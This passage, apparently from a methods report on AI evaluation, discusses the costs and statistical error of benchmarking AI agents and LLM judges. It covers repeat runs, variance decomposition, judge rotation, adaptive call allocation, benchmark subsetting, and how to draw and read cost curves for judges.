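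Dev and colleagues kept to ten or sixteen samples per benchmark to limit both the expense and the work of reviewing the results by hand. The expense looks like the smaller problem. They report what each judge cost per percentage point of accuracy, and multiplying this by the judge's accuracy gives its total cost. No judge cost much more than $2 on any benchmark, and the four judges together cost about $12 across all four benchmarks. Writing and validating the edits probably cost extra, but ten times as many samples would probably still have cost a few hundred dollars at most. It would also have given the reviewers about 800 altered responses per benchmark to read instead of 80, which is a much better reason to stop at ten. They could have compromised by testing 100 samples and reviewing a random fifth of them, or 160 responses per benchmark.

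In *Tracing the Cascade*, Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026) have a weaker case for citing cost. They tested ten models on 1,295 biomedical questions, ran each model once and reported no error bars, which they attribute to "prohibitive" computing costs. Yet they put the cost of the whole evaluation at about $350, so two more runs of everything would have cost about $700. Even without repeats, they could have reported a standard error, which for 1,295 questions is at most 1.4 percentage points, though it would not have captured the variation between runs. They also acknowledge that they haven't checked their judge against expert labels, but that would have taken experts' time, which may well be harder to get than $700.

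OSWorld-Pro ran each of its 18 judge configurations once, "to save cost". A pass with all 18 cost about $2,000, so two more would have cost about $4,000, which is small compared with the cost of 5,000 hours of human labelling. Early trials gave some evidence that repeats were unnecessary, since judge scores differed by no more than 0.6% across three runs.

They also ran each of their 14 agents only once, which saved more. Based on their cost per task, a second run would have cost about $13,000 for the agents and $3,500 for the judge. The top six models completed between 74.4% and 77.7% of the 305 tasks, and each score has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the order of the six is very uncertain. Repeat runs would have removed only part of this uncertainty, because some of it comes from the choice of tasks.

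Precedent seems to have influenced both studies. Wang and colleagues say they ran each model once, following the original OSWorld benchmark. They guess that its creators did so because of the cost and because they expected little variation between runs. Feng and colleagues cite established practice on SWE-bench. A decision that made sense for an expensive benchmark can easily become standard practice on cheaper ones.

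The best-documented budget limit comes from the software company ServiceNow. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026) compared agents that operate business software through a web browser, through a fixed set of tools, or by typing commands. The comparison covered four models and 729 tasks. One pass cost about $8,650, even though programs checked the results and there was no judge to pay for. Ten passes would have cost about $86,500 and required 87,480 attempts.

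Bechard and colleagues repeated only part of the experiment. They ran Gemini 3.1 Pro three times on one of the three software platforms and GPT-5.4 three times on another. The standard deviation of the success rate between runs was 0.5 to 1.4 points on the first platform and 1.9 to 2.2 on the second. With the two Claude models, the command-line agent beat the browser agent by only 1.2 and 1.5 points on the first platform. Given the variation between runs, the researchers did not treat gaps that small as evidence of a real difference.

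Based on average costs per task, each round of these repeats cost only about $425. But the repeats covered only the cheap models, and the result was applied to the expensive ones. The two Claude models account for about 85% of the bill and had no repeats, so nobody knows whether their scores vary by the same amount. Repeating all the GPT-5.4 and Gemini tests ten times, rather than every model's tests, would have cost about $12,700.

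A team can also save money by measuring something easier. OpenAI released a cheaper version of PaperBench in which the judge reads the agent's code but nobody runs it to see whether it reproduces the paper's results. This lowers grading to about $10 a paper and could halve the cost of the attempts. However, o1's scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48. A team could use the savings to run more repeats and measure the cheaper version's score more precisely, but that score would still be only a rough guide to the score on the full version.

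Spending more does not protect against a faulty setup. Kapoor and colleagues paid for a full set of runs on a customer-service benchmark before they discovered that one scaffold's instructions contained examples from the test. They had to discard those results. Repeating the runs eight times would have cost eight times as much and reproduced the same inflated scores. They could have caught the problem at almost no cost by reading the scaffold's instructions first.

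### Time and access

Even a team with enough money can't always do another run. Starace and colleagues at OpenAI left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of PaperBench because they couldn't finish the experiments within Anthropic's rate limits, which cap how much a customer can use a model in a given period. A university group is unlikely to get more access than OpenAI did. Bechard and colleagues also blame rate limits, along with price and the long running time of their agents. Running time is the easiest of these problems to solve. Kapoor and colleagues cut some evaluations from weeks to hours by spreading them over hundreds of virtual machines, although this took a lot of engineering and only works if the provider accepts that many calls at once.

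Outside testers have the least access before a model's release, when their work could still influence the decision to release it. Several described these limits in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026). Some had only days to study a new model, down from weeks. They often shared one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage cap.

A cap on tokens per minute limits how often testers can repeat an evaluation. Suppose a company allows its outside testers a million tokens a minute. An evaluation as large as the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which used 2.5 billion tokens, would take 42 hours of nonstop use. Eight repeats would take two weeks, or eight weeks if four teams shared the allowance equally. A tester with five days would have to settle for a single run or a much smaller set of tasks, whatever their budget.

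Evaluations can also have costs unrelated to tokens. The evaluation company EquiStamp was asked for a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that building it responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

Tests in the physical world are slow as well as expensive. In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) surveyed AI agents that write programs for robots and laboratories, where a single test may require robot time or training a new model. In one of their examples, a full run of a system called Eurekaverse needs only about $15 of language-model calls but also 24 hours on eight graphics processors. They also found that published reports in this area rarely state the cost, the variation between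 runs or how often the judge is wrong. Robot time may explain why a team ran its test only once, but omitting the price and the number of runs from the report saves no time or money.

### Who can afford credible testing?

Hugging Face argues that these costs threaten independent oversight. It estimates that comparing six models on PaperBench with three runs each would cost more than $150,000. Academic groups, journalists and government safety institutes would be limited by money sooner than by technical skill. If only the leading AI companies can afford statistically reliable results on the most demanding benchmarks, the companies that build the systems will also be the ones evaluating them.

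PaperBench shows what a company with a large budget can do. OpenAI's team made three attempts per paper with six models and reported standard errors. It also had people grade attempts at five papers, checked several judges against those grades, and released the human grades. The company doesn't appear to have tilted the results in its own favour, since the best score in the main experiment went to a model from its competitor Anthropic. But an outsider who doubted the agents' scores would have to spend thousands of dollars to check even one of them. Checking the judge would cost much less, with o3-mini grading the same five attempts for about $330 at the original prices.

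Prices have also fallen quickly. Kapoor and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 became 80% cheaper after its release. On the GAIA benchmark, the most expensive run on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost $2,829, while the most expensive of the three runs that Shi and colleagues list for June 2026 cost $1,305. The two leaderboards use different scaffolds, so the comparison is rough. On SWE-bench, costs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard ranged from $0.08 to $32 per task, and the three newer models cost between $1.43 and $1.87. These figures don't suggest that running the same benchmark with a leading model is becoming more expensive.

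Falling prices help more with judges than with agents, though. Evaluators can switch to a cheaper judge if it is good enough, as OpenAI did when it picked o3-mini over o1 and cut its grading bill by more than 90%. They have no such choice about the model they are testing. In OSWorld-Pro, a task cost $9.56 on average with GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.51 with the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored almost as well, but testing Luna doesn't show how Sol performs. Anyone who needs results when a model launches has to pay the launch price, even if it later falls by 80%. Evaluators also move on to longer and harder tasks as models improve.

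Concentration is therefore a minor worry for judge reliability and a much greater one for repeated agent evaluations. A university group can afford the $77 test at the start of this section and, with a modest grant, the $7,800 one. Eight runs of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard would strain almost any academic budget. Outsiders can sometimes find the money, as Kapoor and colleagues did from several foundations and Princeton University. They also received free credits from OpenAI to test its models, which is sensible but means that part of an independent evaluation depended on a donation from a company it was evaluating. Such funds would go further if groups shared detailed results instead of each paying for the same run.

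Even well-funded outside testers depend on the developer for access to a model before its release. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, told Axios that companies grant this access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. He attributes the short deadlines, limited access and expensive benchmarks to that dependence. A grant would pay for more repeat runs, but it wouldn't give the tester another week with the model or a higher usage cap.

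## Should a fixed budget buy more items, more repeats or more judges?

Suppose the publisher can afford 80 judge calls. One judge could grade 80 essays or five attempts at each of 16 questions, or five judges could all grade the same 16 essays. Judging costs the same in all three designs, but the error in the final average differs. In most pipelines with a judge, dividing many items among several judges reduces that error most for the money, and repeated attempts reduce it least. A small pilot can usually reveal the exceptions before most of the money is spent.

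### Four sources of error

Grades vary because some questions are harder than others, the model under test does better on some attempts than on others, and some judges are harsher. The remaining variation, such as one judge's dislike of a particular essay, is noise. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is a convenient measure of each source because the variances of independent sources add up to the total variance. Splitting the total into its sources is called variance decomposition, and psychologists have long used it to decide how many human raters and test items a study needs.

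*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) applied it to language-model judges. Five models each answered the 80 two-part questions of MT-Bench ten times, and all five graded every answer from 1 to 10. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2's answers.

| Source of variation | Variance | What reduces its effect on the average |
|---|---|---|
| I: differences between items | 0.634 | More items |
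| A: differences between the model's answers to one item | 0.076 | More items, or more answers to each |
| J: differences between judges | 0.339 | More judges |
| E: leftover noise | 0.564 | More of anything |

Suppose an evaluation has n items, m answers to each item and K judges, drawn from a panel of P, who each grade every answer. The variance of the average score is

I/n + A/(nm) + E/(nmK) + (J/K) × (P − K)/(P − 1)

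and the standard error is its square root. The last fraction is 1 when a single judge does all the grading and 0 when the whole panel takes part. The judge term contains neither n nor m, so neither more items nor more answers can reduce it.

With one judge and one answer to each of the 80 questions, the first three terms add up to 0.016 and the judge term is 0.339. The standard error is √0.355, or about 0.60 points, and almost all of it comes from the choice of judge. GPT-5.2's average grade was 7.91 when Qwen 2.5 7B was the judge and 9.71 when Gemini 3 Flash was. Grading 800 questions instead of 80 would lower the standard error only to 0.58. An evaluator who calculated the standard error in the usual way, from the spread of one judge's grades on those 800 questions, would report 0.04.

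### Taking turns

CyclicJudge shuffles the 80 questions and assigns them to the five judges in turn, so each judge grades 16. The harsh judges then offset the lenient ones, the judge term disappears, and the standard error falls to √0.016, or about 0.13. The number of calls stays the same. The table applies the same variances to other designs.

| Design | Judge calls | Answers needed | Standard error |
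|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, 80 items | 80 | 80 | 0.60 |
| One judge, 80 items, ten answers to each | 800 | 800 | 0.59 |
| One judge, 800 items | 800 | 800 | 0.58 |
| Five judges all grade the same 16 items | 80 | 16 | 0.23 |
| A randomly chosen judge for each of 80 items | 80 | 80 | 0.14 |
| Five judges take turns over 80 items | 80 | 80 | 0.13 |
| Five judges all grade the same 80 items | 400 | 80 | 0.10 |

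Most of the gain comes from using several judges, not from how they are assigned to items. Picking a judge at random for each item is nearly as good as a strict rotation, at least for an average over 80 items.

Zhu and colleagues count only judge calls and treat the answers as free. That is reasonable for essays but not for agents, whose attempts often cost far more than the grading. When answers are expensive, it makes sense to have the whole panel grade each one. With GPT-5.2's variances, this is the better use of the budget when a judge call costs less than about 16% as much as an answer. In OSWorld-Pro, an attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol cost $9.56 on average and a judgment cost at most about $0.82, so extra judges would have been worth paying for. PaperBench, at $400 per attempt and $66 for grading, is close to break-even.

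Rotation also makes rankings steadier. Zhu and colleagues repeatedly sampled their MT-Bench data and counted how often the top model differed from the full panel's top model.

| Who grades | Different winner with 5 calls per question | With 50 calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 51% | about 50% |
| A random judge for each answer | 33% | 6.7% |
| All five judges for each answer | 27% | 2.5% |
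| Five judges in rotation | 20% | 0.2% |

Increasing the budget tenfold did not improve the single judge's results. However, picking a different winner is not always a serious mistake here, because the panel scored Gemini 3 Flash only 0.03 points above GPT-5.2. The choice of judge also matters less for comparisons than for absolute scores, since a harsh judge marks both models down. The five judges' scores for GPT-5.2 have a standard deviation of 0.58, while the standard deviation of the gaps they found between GPT-5.2 and Gemini is only about 0.25. Most of the variation in the gaps comes from GPT-5.2, which scored itself 0.47 points above Gemini, while the other four judges put Gemini slightly ahead. On MindEval, a benchmark of simulated mental-health conversations, using a single judge changed the winner 20% of the time, while the three designs with several judges never did.

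Rotation estimates the panel's average grade, which may itself be wrong. If all five judges reward long answers, averaging their grades won't remove that bias. The panel also gives a fifth of the weight to Qwen 2.5 7B, which scored all five models between 7.87 and 8.02 and ranked itself joint first, although the panel ranked it last. If the publisher treats the five judges as a sample of those it could have used, the differences between them count as error again. The standard error is then about 0.3, which is still far better than with one judge but more than twice 0.13.

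Zhu and colleagues prove that rotation is optimal assuming all judges cost the same, and leave the best allocation for unequal prices to future work. At the two prices from the previous section, rotating among four cheap judges and one expensive one would spend 96% of the budget on the expensive judge. Zhu and colleagues also treat each judge's bias as constant. A judge that is harsh on poems but lenient on code doesn't fit this assumption, and the difference becomes part of the leftover noise, which rotation reduces only as fast as the number of calls grows.

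An evaluator can't avoid this by measuring a judge's harshness once and correcting for it afterwards, because harshness can change between benchmarks. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on MindEval.

### These questions, or questions like them?

Whether differences between items count as error depends on the claim being made. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

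Repeats are much more useful for benchmark accuracy. If the five judges take turns grading GPT-5.2 and the claim covers only the 80 MT-Bench questions, the item term drops out, and collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the standard error from 0.09 to 0.03. For a claim about similar questions, it lowers the standard error from 0.13 to 0.09, and further repeats barely help because the 80 questions are only a sample of them.

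The publisher probably wants to know how well the model writes essays in general, so it should buy more questions. A company checking whether an update broke anything on its own fixed test set should buy more repeats.

Many published error bars measure only how much scores vary when the same tasks are rerun. PaperBench, MLE-bench and Terminal-Bench 2.0 all calculate theirs this way, according to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026). On Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work, the published intervals do not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. When Messing also accounted for the choice of tasks and scaffold, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

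Keller and colleagues estimate accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, which predicts the probability of a correct answer from the question's difficulty and the AI model's underlying ability. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, this often produces narrower uncertainty intervals than simple averaging but requires more assumptions. NIST tested the method on 22 AI models and three benchmarks. The estimated difficulties can also help identify faulty questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, they were only weakly related to how hard the question writers thought their questions were.

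The same analysis can show whether more items, repeats or judges will help. Models averaged about 83% on two sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. One set is about small tables of data, and the other is about whether arguments are logically valid. Models answered each table question fairly consistently, but some table questions were much harder than others. On the logic questions, more of the variation came from inconsistent answers to the same question. If the evaluator can't get new questions, repeats will therefore help more on the logic set than on the table set. The UK's AI Security Institute has proposed a related approach that estimates a model's performance and assesses the autograder at the same time.

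### A small pilot first

Messing adds the wording of the judge's instructions and the temperature setting to the list of error sources, and calls the combined error "total evaluation error". The main demonstration uses AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons, which also funded the work. Three judges decided whether 141 responses from four AI models were safe, with repeats and several wordings of the instructions. Messing then projected the standard error and cost of 360 possible designs.

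| Design | Cost | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 141 items, one prompt, one judge | 1× | Baseline |
| Fewer items, more judges | 1× | 9% lower |
| 141 items, three prompts, three judges | 9× | 49% lower |
| 141 items, five prompts, three judges, eight repeats | 120× | A further 5% lower |

Differences between judges made up 43.8% of the variance. Another 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular items, and 12.4% from judges reacting differently to changes in wording. Wording, averaged over judges, accounted for less than 0.5%. Repeats barely improved the overall average because the call-to-call noise had already averaged out over the items.

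At the same cost, redesigning the test gained 9%, far less than CyclicJudge's improvement from 0.60 to 0.13. The two studies measure different things. Messing's formula accounts for judges outside the panel, so three judges still leave a third of the judge variance. It also assumes that every judge grades every item, so each extra judge uses calls that could have gone to new items.

The price of a call determines whether the most expensive design is wasteful. That design needs 16,920 calls, while the one with three prompts and three judges needs 1,269. At $0.0016 a call, the difference is $25, which is too small to matter. At $0.162 a call, it is about $2,500, which would be better spent on more judges or items.

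On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, an answer key replaces the judge and the priorities change. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance, and prompt wording less than 3%. Messing compared three ways to use the same number of calls on a pool of 200 questions. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan based on the variance decomposition. The plan used new questions first, then new prompt wordings once the pool ran out. Asking each question once worked as well as the plan until the questions ran out, which left any remaining calls unused. With large budgets, the plan had about half as much error. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, though, so an evaluator using the full test would rarely run out.

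The best way to spend a fixed budget depends on the pipeline, as AILuminate needed more judges and MMLU needed more questions. Messing recommends running a small pilot that tests every judge with every wording under consideration, then calculating which addition would reduce the error most. For the publisher, a pilot of 20 essays with four judges, two wordings and two repeats would take 320 calls and cost between 51 cents and $52, less than 1% of the cost of the 48,000 judge calls in the previous section. In one of Messing's checks, a pilot led to the same broad advice as a study eight times its size.

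A pilot can also reveal mistakes that averaging would not fix. One of Messing's MMLU prompts left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off before they reached an answer. If those replies had been counted as wrong, prompt wording would have appeared to cause 70% of the variance. Messing rightly removed the faulty prompt.

A pilot with four judges gives only a rough estimate of how much judges in general differ. If judges' average grades follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation runs from a little over half the estimate to nearly four times it. The publisher can still use the pilot to compare the four judges it has.

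Repeats alone would make a poor pilot because they don't show how a judge responds to different wordings. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes two judges that each choose response A half the time. One picks at random on every call. The other always gives the same verdict for a given wording, but half of the wordings lead it to A and half to B. Repeating one prompt would reveal the first judge's randomness but not the second's sensitivity to wording. In the paper's experiments, lowering the temperature of a Qwen judge to zero nearly eliminated the variation between identical calls, while its sensitivity to wording rose almost fivefold. An evaluator who looked only at repeats would have thought the judge had become much more reliable.

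### More calls for erratic items

So far, every item has received the same number of calls. A judge may give one essay a 4 every time and another anything from 2 to 5, so scoring both equally often seems wasteful. Adaptive allocation gives more calls to items whose scores vary more.

Suppose repeated grades have a variance of 0.1 for essay A and 0.9 for essay B, and the publisher has 20 calls to divide between them.

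| Split of the 20 calls | Calls for A and B | Standard error for A | Standard error for B | Standard error of their average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10 and 10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| In proportion to variance | 2 and 18 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| In proportion to standard deviation | 5 and 15 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.14 |

Allocating calls in proportion to variance makes the two errors equal, which minimizes the larger one. An equal split would need 36 calls to get the larger error that low. But for the same number of calls, both methods give the same error in the average, however many items there are. To reduce that error, the publisher should allocate calls in proportion to the standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

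*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) presents a method for minimizing the largest error on any single item. The variance of each item's grades isn't known in advance, so the method first estimates it by grading every item the same number of times. It then gives each further call to the item with the highest ratio of estimated variance to calls so far. The estimates are deliberately high, so that an item isn't neglected because its first few grades happened to agree.

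Saha and colleagues tested adaptive allocation on 1,000 responses from HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings, using two small judges and four qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity. They report that it needs about half as many calls as an equal split, which slightly overstates the saving. In four of the eight combinations of judge and quality, 50,000 adaptive calls matched or beat 100,000 calls split equally. In the other four they fell somewhat short, though they always beat 50,000 calls split equally. The result also depends on a setting that was tuned on the same experiments, and a poor choice of that setting removed most of the benefit.

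The warm-up alone used about 20 calls per response, so the method wouldn't help a publisher that planned to grade each essay five times. It suits cases where each verdict matters individually, such as deciding which responses to remove from a training set. Like any repeated grading, it can't correct a judge's bias. A later section covers whether averaging a judge's repeated scores makes them more accurate.

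In *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to judges with different prices. For each item, they multiply each judge's price per call by the variance of its scores and give all the calls to the judge with the lowest product. They would therefore choose a judge at $0.0016 a call over one at $0.162 unless the variance of the cheaper judge's scores was about 100 times as high.

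This conflicts with CyclicJudge, which spreads calls over the whole panel. Lee and colleagues assume that judges are right on average and differ only in noise, whereas Zhu and colleagues assume that each judge has its own bias. The evidence on judges favors the second assumption. For example, one small Qwen judge had the worst position bias of 21 judges, but its repeated verdicts agreed almost perfectly, so it would appear to be good value under the price rule. Lee and colleagues say that their assumption may be a reasonable approximation after calibration, which corrects the judges' biases.

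### Fewer items and shorter runs

Evaluators can also save money by removing items that do little to help rank models. An item that every model passes, or every model fails, doesn't help at all. A common measure of an item's usefulness is p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that pass it. This is highest, at 0.25, when half the models pass, and falls to about 0.05 when 95% do.

Static tests, where a model answers each question once, can be made much smaller. Hugging Face describes an analysis of HELM, a broad collection of language-model tests, that produced almost the same ranking with 0.5% to 1% of the computing. Another project, tinyBenchmarks, used 100 of MMLU's 14,000 questions to estimate scores on the full test with an error of about 2%.

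Hugging Face puts the saving for agents at only 2 to 3.5 times, based on *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026). Ndzomga kept only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had passed. This removed 44–70% of the tasks, a saving of 1.8 to 3.3 times. The rankings stayed close to the originals, with an average rank correlation of 0.94 and a worst case of 0.87. An unlucky random selection of the same size could lower the correlation to 0.54, although on Terminal-Bench random selection did just as well on average.

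Agent benchmarks have fewer tasks to remove. Those in Ndzomga's study had between 45 and 307, so a hundredfold cut would leave about three at most. Each remaining task still requires a long, expensive run, and its result may change if the run is repeated. An agent's success also depends on its scaffold, so the chosen tasks have to work for scaffolds built later. Five to ten agents must complete the full benchmark before anyone can tell which tasks to keep, so the method is worthwhile only for a leaderboard that will receive many more entries.

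Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) avoid that initial cost in *Evaluating More with Less* by choosing tasks from their descriptions alone. One of their methods sorts tasks into categories, by features such as source and length, and takes one from each category in turn. Testing GPT-5.2 Codex on 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified cost $47 instead of $225, and the estimated success rate was off by 0.8 percentage points. A random sample of 100 tasks would typically be off by about 4 points, so luck may have helped. Still, the method had the lowest median error on five of the ten benchmarks in the study.

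Evaluators can also shorten each run. Shi and colleagues' EarlyEval stops a run once the outcome is predictable. After every step, one classifier estimates whether success is likely and another whether failure is, using signs such as an agent repeating an edit and getting the same error. In one example, an agent fixed a bug at step 23 and then spent another 22 steps testing the fix. Across three benchmarks, EarlyEval saved 13–26% of the steps, and 89–97% of its predictions were correct. Evaluators could combine early stopping with a smaller set of tasks, but the saving is modest. Stopping early also leaves transcripts unfinished, which is a problem for testing a judge on complete ones.

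### Choosing items to test a judge

A subset of tasks that ranks models well may be a poor choice for testing a judge. Ndzomga's filter drops the tasks that almost every agent passes or fails, but some of a judge's worst errors are passing a hopeless response or failing an excellent one. The filter could even hide a faulty judge, because if the judge wrongly fails every answer to a question, the filter will treat the question as too hard and drop it. Dropping tasks also changes the mix of good and bad responses, which changes Cohen's kappa.

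Preserving a ranking is easier than preserving the scores behind it. When Ndzomga used subsets to predict the scores of agents with unfamiliar scaffolds, the rankings held up, but even the best method on each benchmark explained only 65% of the variation in scores on average. Ndzomga therefore advises against using the filter for absolute claims, which would include a claim that a judge is right 90% of the time.

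Asgari and colleagues found a similar conflict between estimating a success rate and finding failures. To find failures, they had a language model rate the difficulty of each task and ran the tasks rated hardest first. GPT-5.2 Codex failed 53.0% of the tasks selected this way, compared with 27.4% of randomly chosen ones. The harder set is more useful to a developer looking for bugs, but it greatly overstates how often the agent fails.

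The publisher has both aims when it tests its judge, so it could use 80 of its 100 reference grades on randomly chosen essays and 20 on essays likely to fool the judge, such as fluent ones with no argument. It should report the two results separately, because only the random 80 can show how often the judge is wrong on ordinary essays.

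## How is a cost curve for judges drawn and read?

A cost curve helps the publisher decide which judges are worth considering before it spends much on testing. It plots each candidate judge as a point, with the cost per judgment on the horizontal axis and agreement with human graders on the vertical axis. Drawing it requires a set of human grades and a careful record of costs, which are easier to get wrong than the grades.

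### From graded essays to a chart

The first step is to fix a sample of items with reference grades, which every candidate then judges with the same rubric. Frohn (2026), in *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, used 900 conversations in which high-school students explained their mathematics to an AI assistant. Three trained people scored each conversation on two or three pass-or-fail criteria, which gave 2,100 majority verdicts. The candidates should not help produce the reference grades. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), two of the eight judges had helped create the labels. The paper argues that this doesn't explain its findings, partly because people checked a subset of the labels.

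A candidate is a model with particular settings, because settings can matter as much as the model. Frohn ran five models at three or four levels of reasoning effort, which gave 19 points to plot. Kappa also differed by temperature. For GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, it was 0.56 at temperature 0 and 0.75 at temperature 1. That gap is suspiciously large. A model at temperature 0 normally gives its most common answer, and Nano's repeated verdicts at temperature 1 agreed closely with one another, so the two settings should have given similar verdicts. It would be wise to rerun both settings before plotting either.

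The next step is to record each judge's actual cost. Providers usually bill hidden reasoning as output, so the length of the visible reply is a poor guide to the price of a call. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that reasoning made up a median of 94.7% of the spending on generated tokens in runs that used it. Ranking models by list price may not rank them by actual cost. *RealityBench* (2026), a test of how well models document physical work from images, gives prices and costs for the same 1,378 items. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the same input price per token as Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and half the output price, but it cost $8.67 while Gemini cost $0.73, because DeepSeek generated about 4,900 reasoning tokens per item and Gemini generated none.

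Such reversals are common. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first found them in 21.8% of comparisons between reasoning models, with cost differences of up to 28-fold, and later revised the share to about one in three. Models also split text into tokens differently. *Switchcraft* (2026) found that one small Qwen model used about twice as many input tokens as the GPT models for the same prompts.

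Failed calls cost money as well. Huang, Chew and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Scalable Test Coverage Evaluation*, adjust for them like this:

cost per usable verdict = cost per call / share of first attempts that return a usable verdict

One open-weight model returned a usable verdict on 85.4% of first attempts, so its cost rose from $0.53 to $0.63 per 1,000 verdicts. The formula assumes that a failed call costs as much as a successful one and that a retry is as likely to fail as a first attempt. Adding up the billed usage of every attempt avoids both assumptions. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) also checked the totals against changes in the account balance.

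A logarithmic cost axis is usually best. Huang and colleagues' 20 configurations cost between $0.45 and $78.96 per 1,000 verdicts, and on a linear axis most of them would crowd against the left edge.

The chart should also include a judge that costs nothing, such as a rule that always chooses the longer response. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (Salinas, Swelam and Hutter, 2025) tested judges on pairs of responses where the human verdict could be either response or a tie. The length rule matched 42% of the human verdicts. PandaLM-7B, a model trained specifically to judge, matched 38% and cost $6 per 1,000 verdicts.

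### The frontier and its error bars

A judge is on the Pareto frontier if no other judge beats it on both cost and quality. A judge off the frontier is a poor buy because some other judge is at least as good and costs no more. These are the frontier points in Frohn's data, at March 2026 prices.

| Judge | Reasoning effort | Cost per 1,000 calls | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | None | $0.27 | 0.750 |
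| GPT-5.4 Mini | None | $0.95 | 0.756 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | High | $1.85 | 0.763 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | High | $1.91 | 0.771 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Medium | $2.81 | 0.782 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | $3.88 | 0.794 |

Frohn leaves GPT-5.4 Mini at high effort out of his description of the frontier, although no cheaper configuration had a higher kappa. The two Gemini 3 Flash rows are in the right order. The model used more reasoning tokens at medium effort than at high effort, and Frohn saw the same pattern when he sampled again.

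The omission makes little practical difference, because most of these points are too close to tell apart. If students met about half of the criteria, the 95% interval for each kappa extends nearly 0.03 on either side, while the whole frontier spans only 0.044. In Frohn's analysis, Gemini 3.1 Pro was significantly more accurate than the other four models, which did not differ significantly from one another. A cautious reader would therefore choose between a cheap judge and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

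Separate error bars can also make a real difference look doubtful. All the judges grade the same items and tend to make errors on the same ones, so an interval on the difference between two judges is more informative. The usual method is to bootstrap the items, keeping both judges' verdicts on each item together and recomputing the difference for each resample. Huang and colleagues' ranges reflect only the variation across five runs on the same 100 items, so they understate the uncertainty.

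Cost estimates need intervals too, because a few calls can account for much of the total. Moon gave Claude Fable 5 thirty competition mathematics problems, and one call cost $1.99, nearly a third of the total. The average was $0.22 a call, with a 95% interval from $0.11 to $0.37. Frohn estimated each configuration's token use from only 20 conversations. That is probably enough for a judge that writes 50 tokens, but the estimate could be far off for one that reasons at length.

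### RAND's cost table

RAND's Judge Reliability Harness includes cost curves in its reports, and Dev and colleagues publish a table of costs for their four judges. The table gives dollars per accuracy point, which is total cost divided by average accuracy in percent. The brackets below show each judge's estimated total cost, calculated by multiplying this ratio by the judge's average accuracy, as in an earlier section. These estimates do not appear in the paper, and the smallest are very rough because the published ratios have only four decimal places.

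| Benchmark | Llama 4 Maverick | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE (essays) | $0.0008 ($0.04) | $0.0073 ($0.39) | $0.0430 ($2.08) | $0.0260 ($0.97) |
| HarmBench | $0.0015 ($0.11) | $0.0132 ($0.82) | $0.0190 ($1.18) | $0.0352 ($2.13) |
| FORTRESS | $0.0016 ($0.13) | $0.0108 ($0.69) | $0.0150 ($1.05) | $0.0230 ($1.60) |
| AgentHarm (Claude is Opus 4.5) | $0.0001 ($0.01) | $0.0007 ($0.06) | $0.0013 ($0.12) | $0.0050 ($0.41) |
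| "Overall" (total bill) | $0.0010 ($0.29) | $0.0080 ($1.95) | $0.0196 ($4.43) | $0.0223 ($5.10) |

These bills are small, which the ratio doesn't show. GPT-4o cost more than 50 times as much per point as Llama on the essays, but the difference was two dollars.

Dollars per accuracy point is also a bad way to choose a judge. Suppose one judge is right 50% of the time and costs $1, and another is right 90% of the time and costs $3. The first costs 2 cents per point and the second 3.3 cents, so the first looks better. But on yes-or-no questions, the first judge is no more accurate than a coin flip, which is free and would therefore rank above both judges. *Policy-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Effective Reasoning* (2026), which reports accuracy divided by cost, warns that the measure may be meaningful only for methods of similar accuracy.

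Cost per correct answer is an average, but the choice between models depends on what the extra accuracy costs. On Moon's mathematics problems, GPT-5.6 Terra solved 28 of 30 at 2.5 cents per correct answer, and Fable solved all 30 at 21.6 cents. The two additional correct answers therefore cost $5.78, or $2.89 each.

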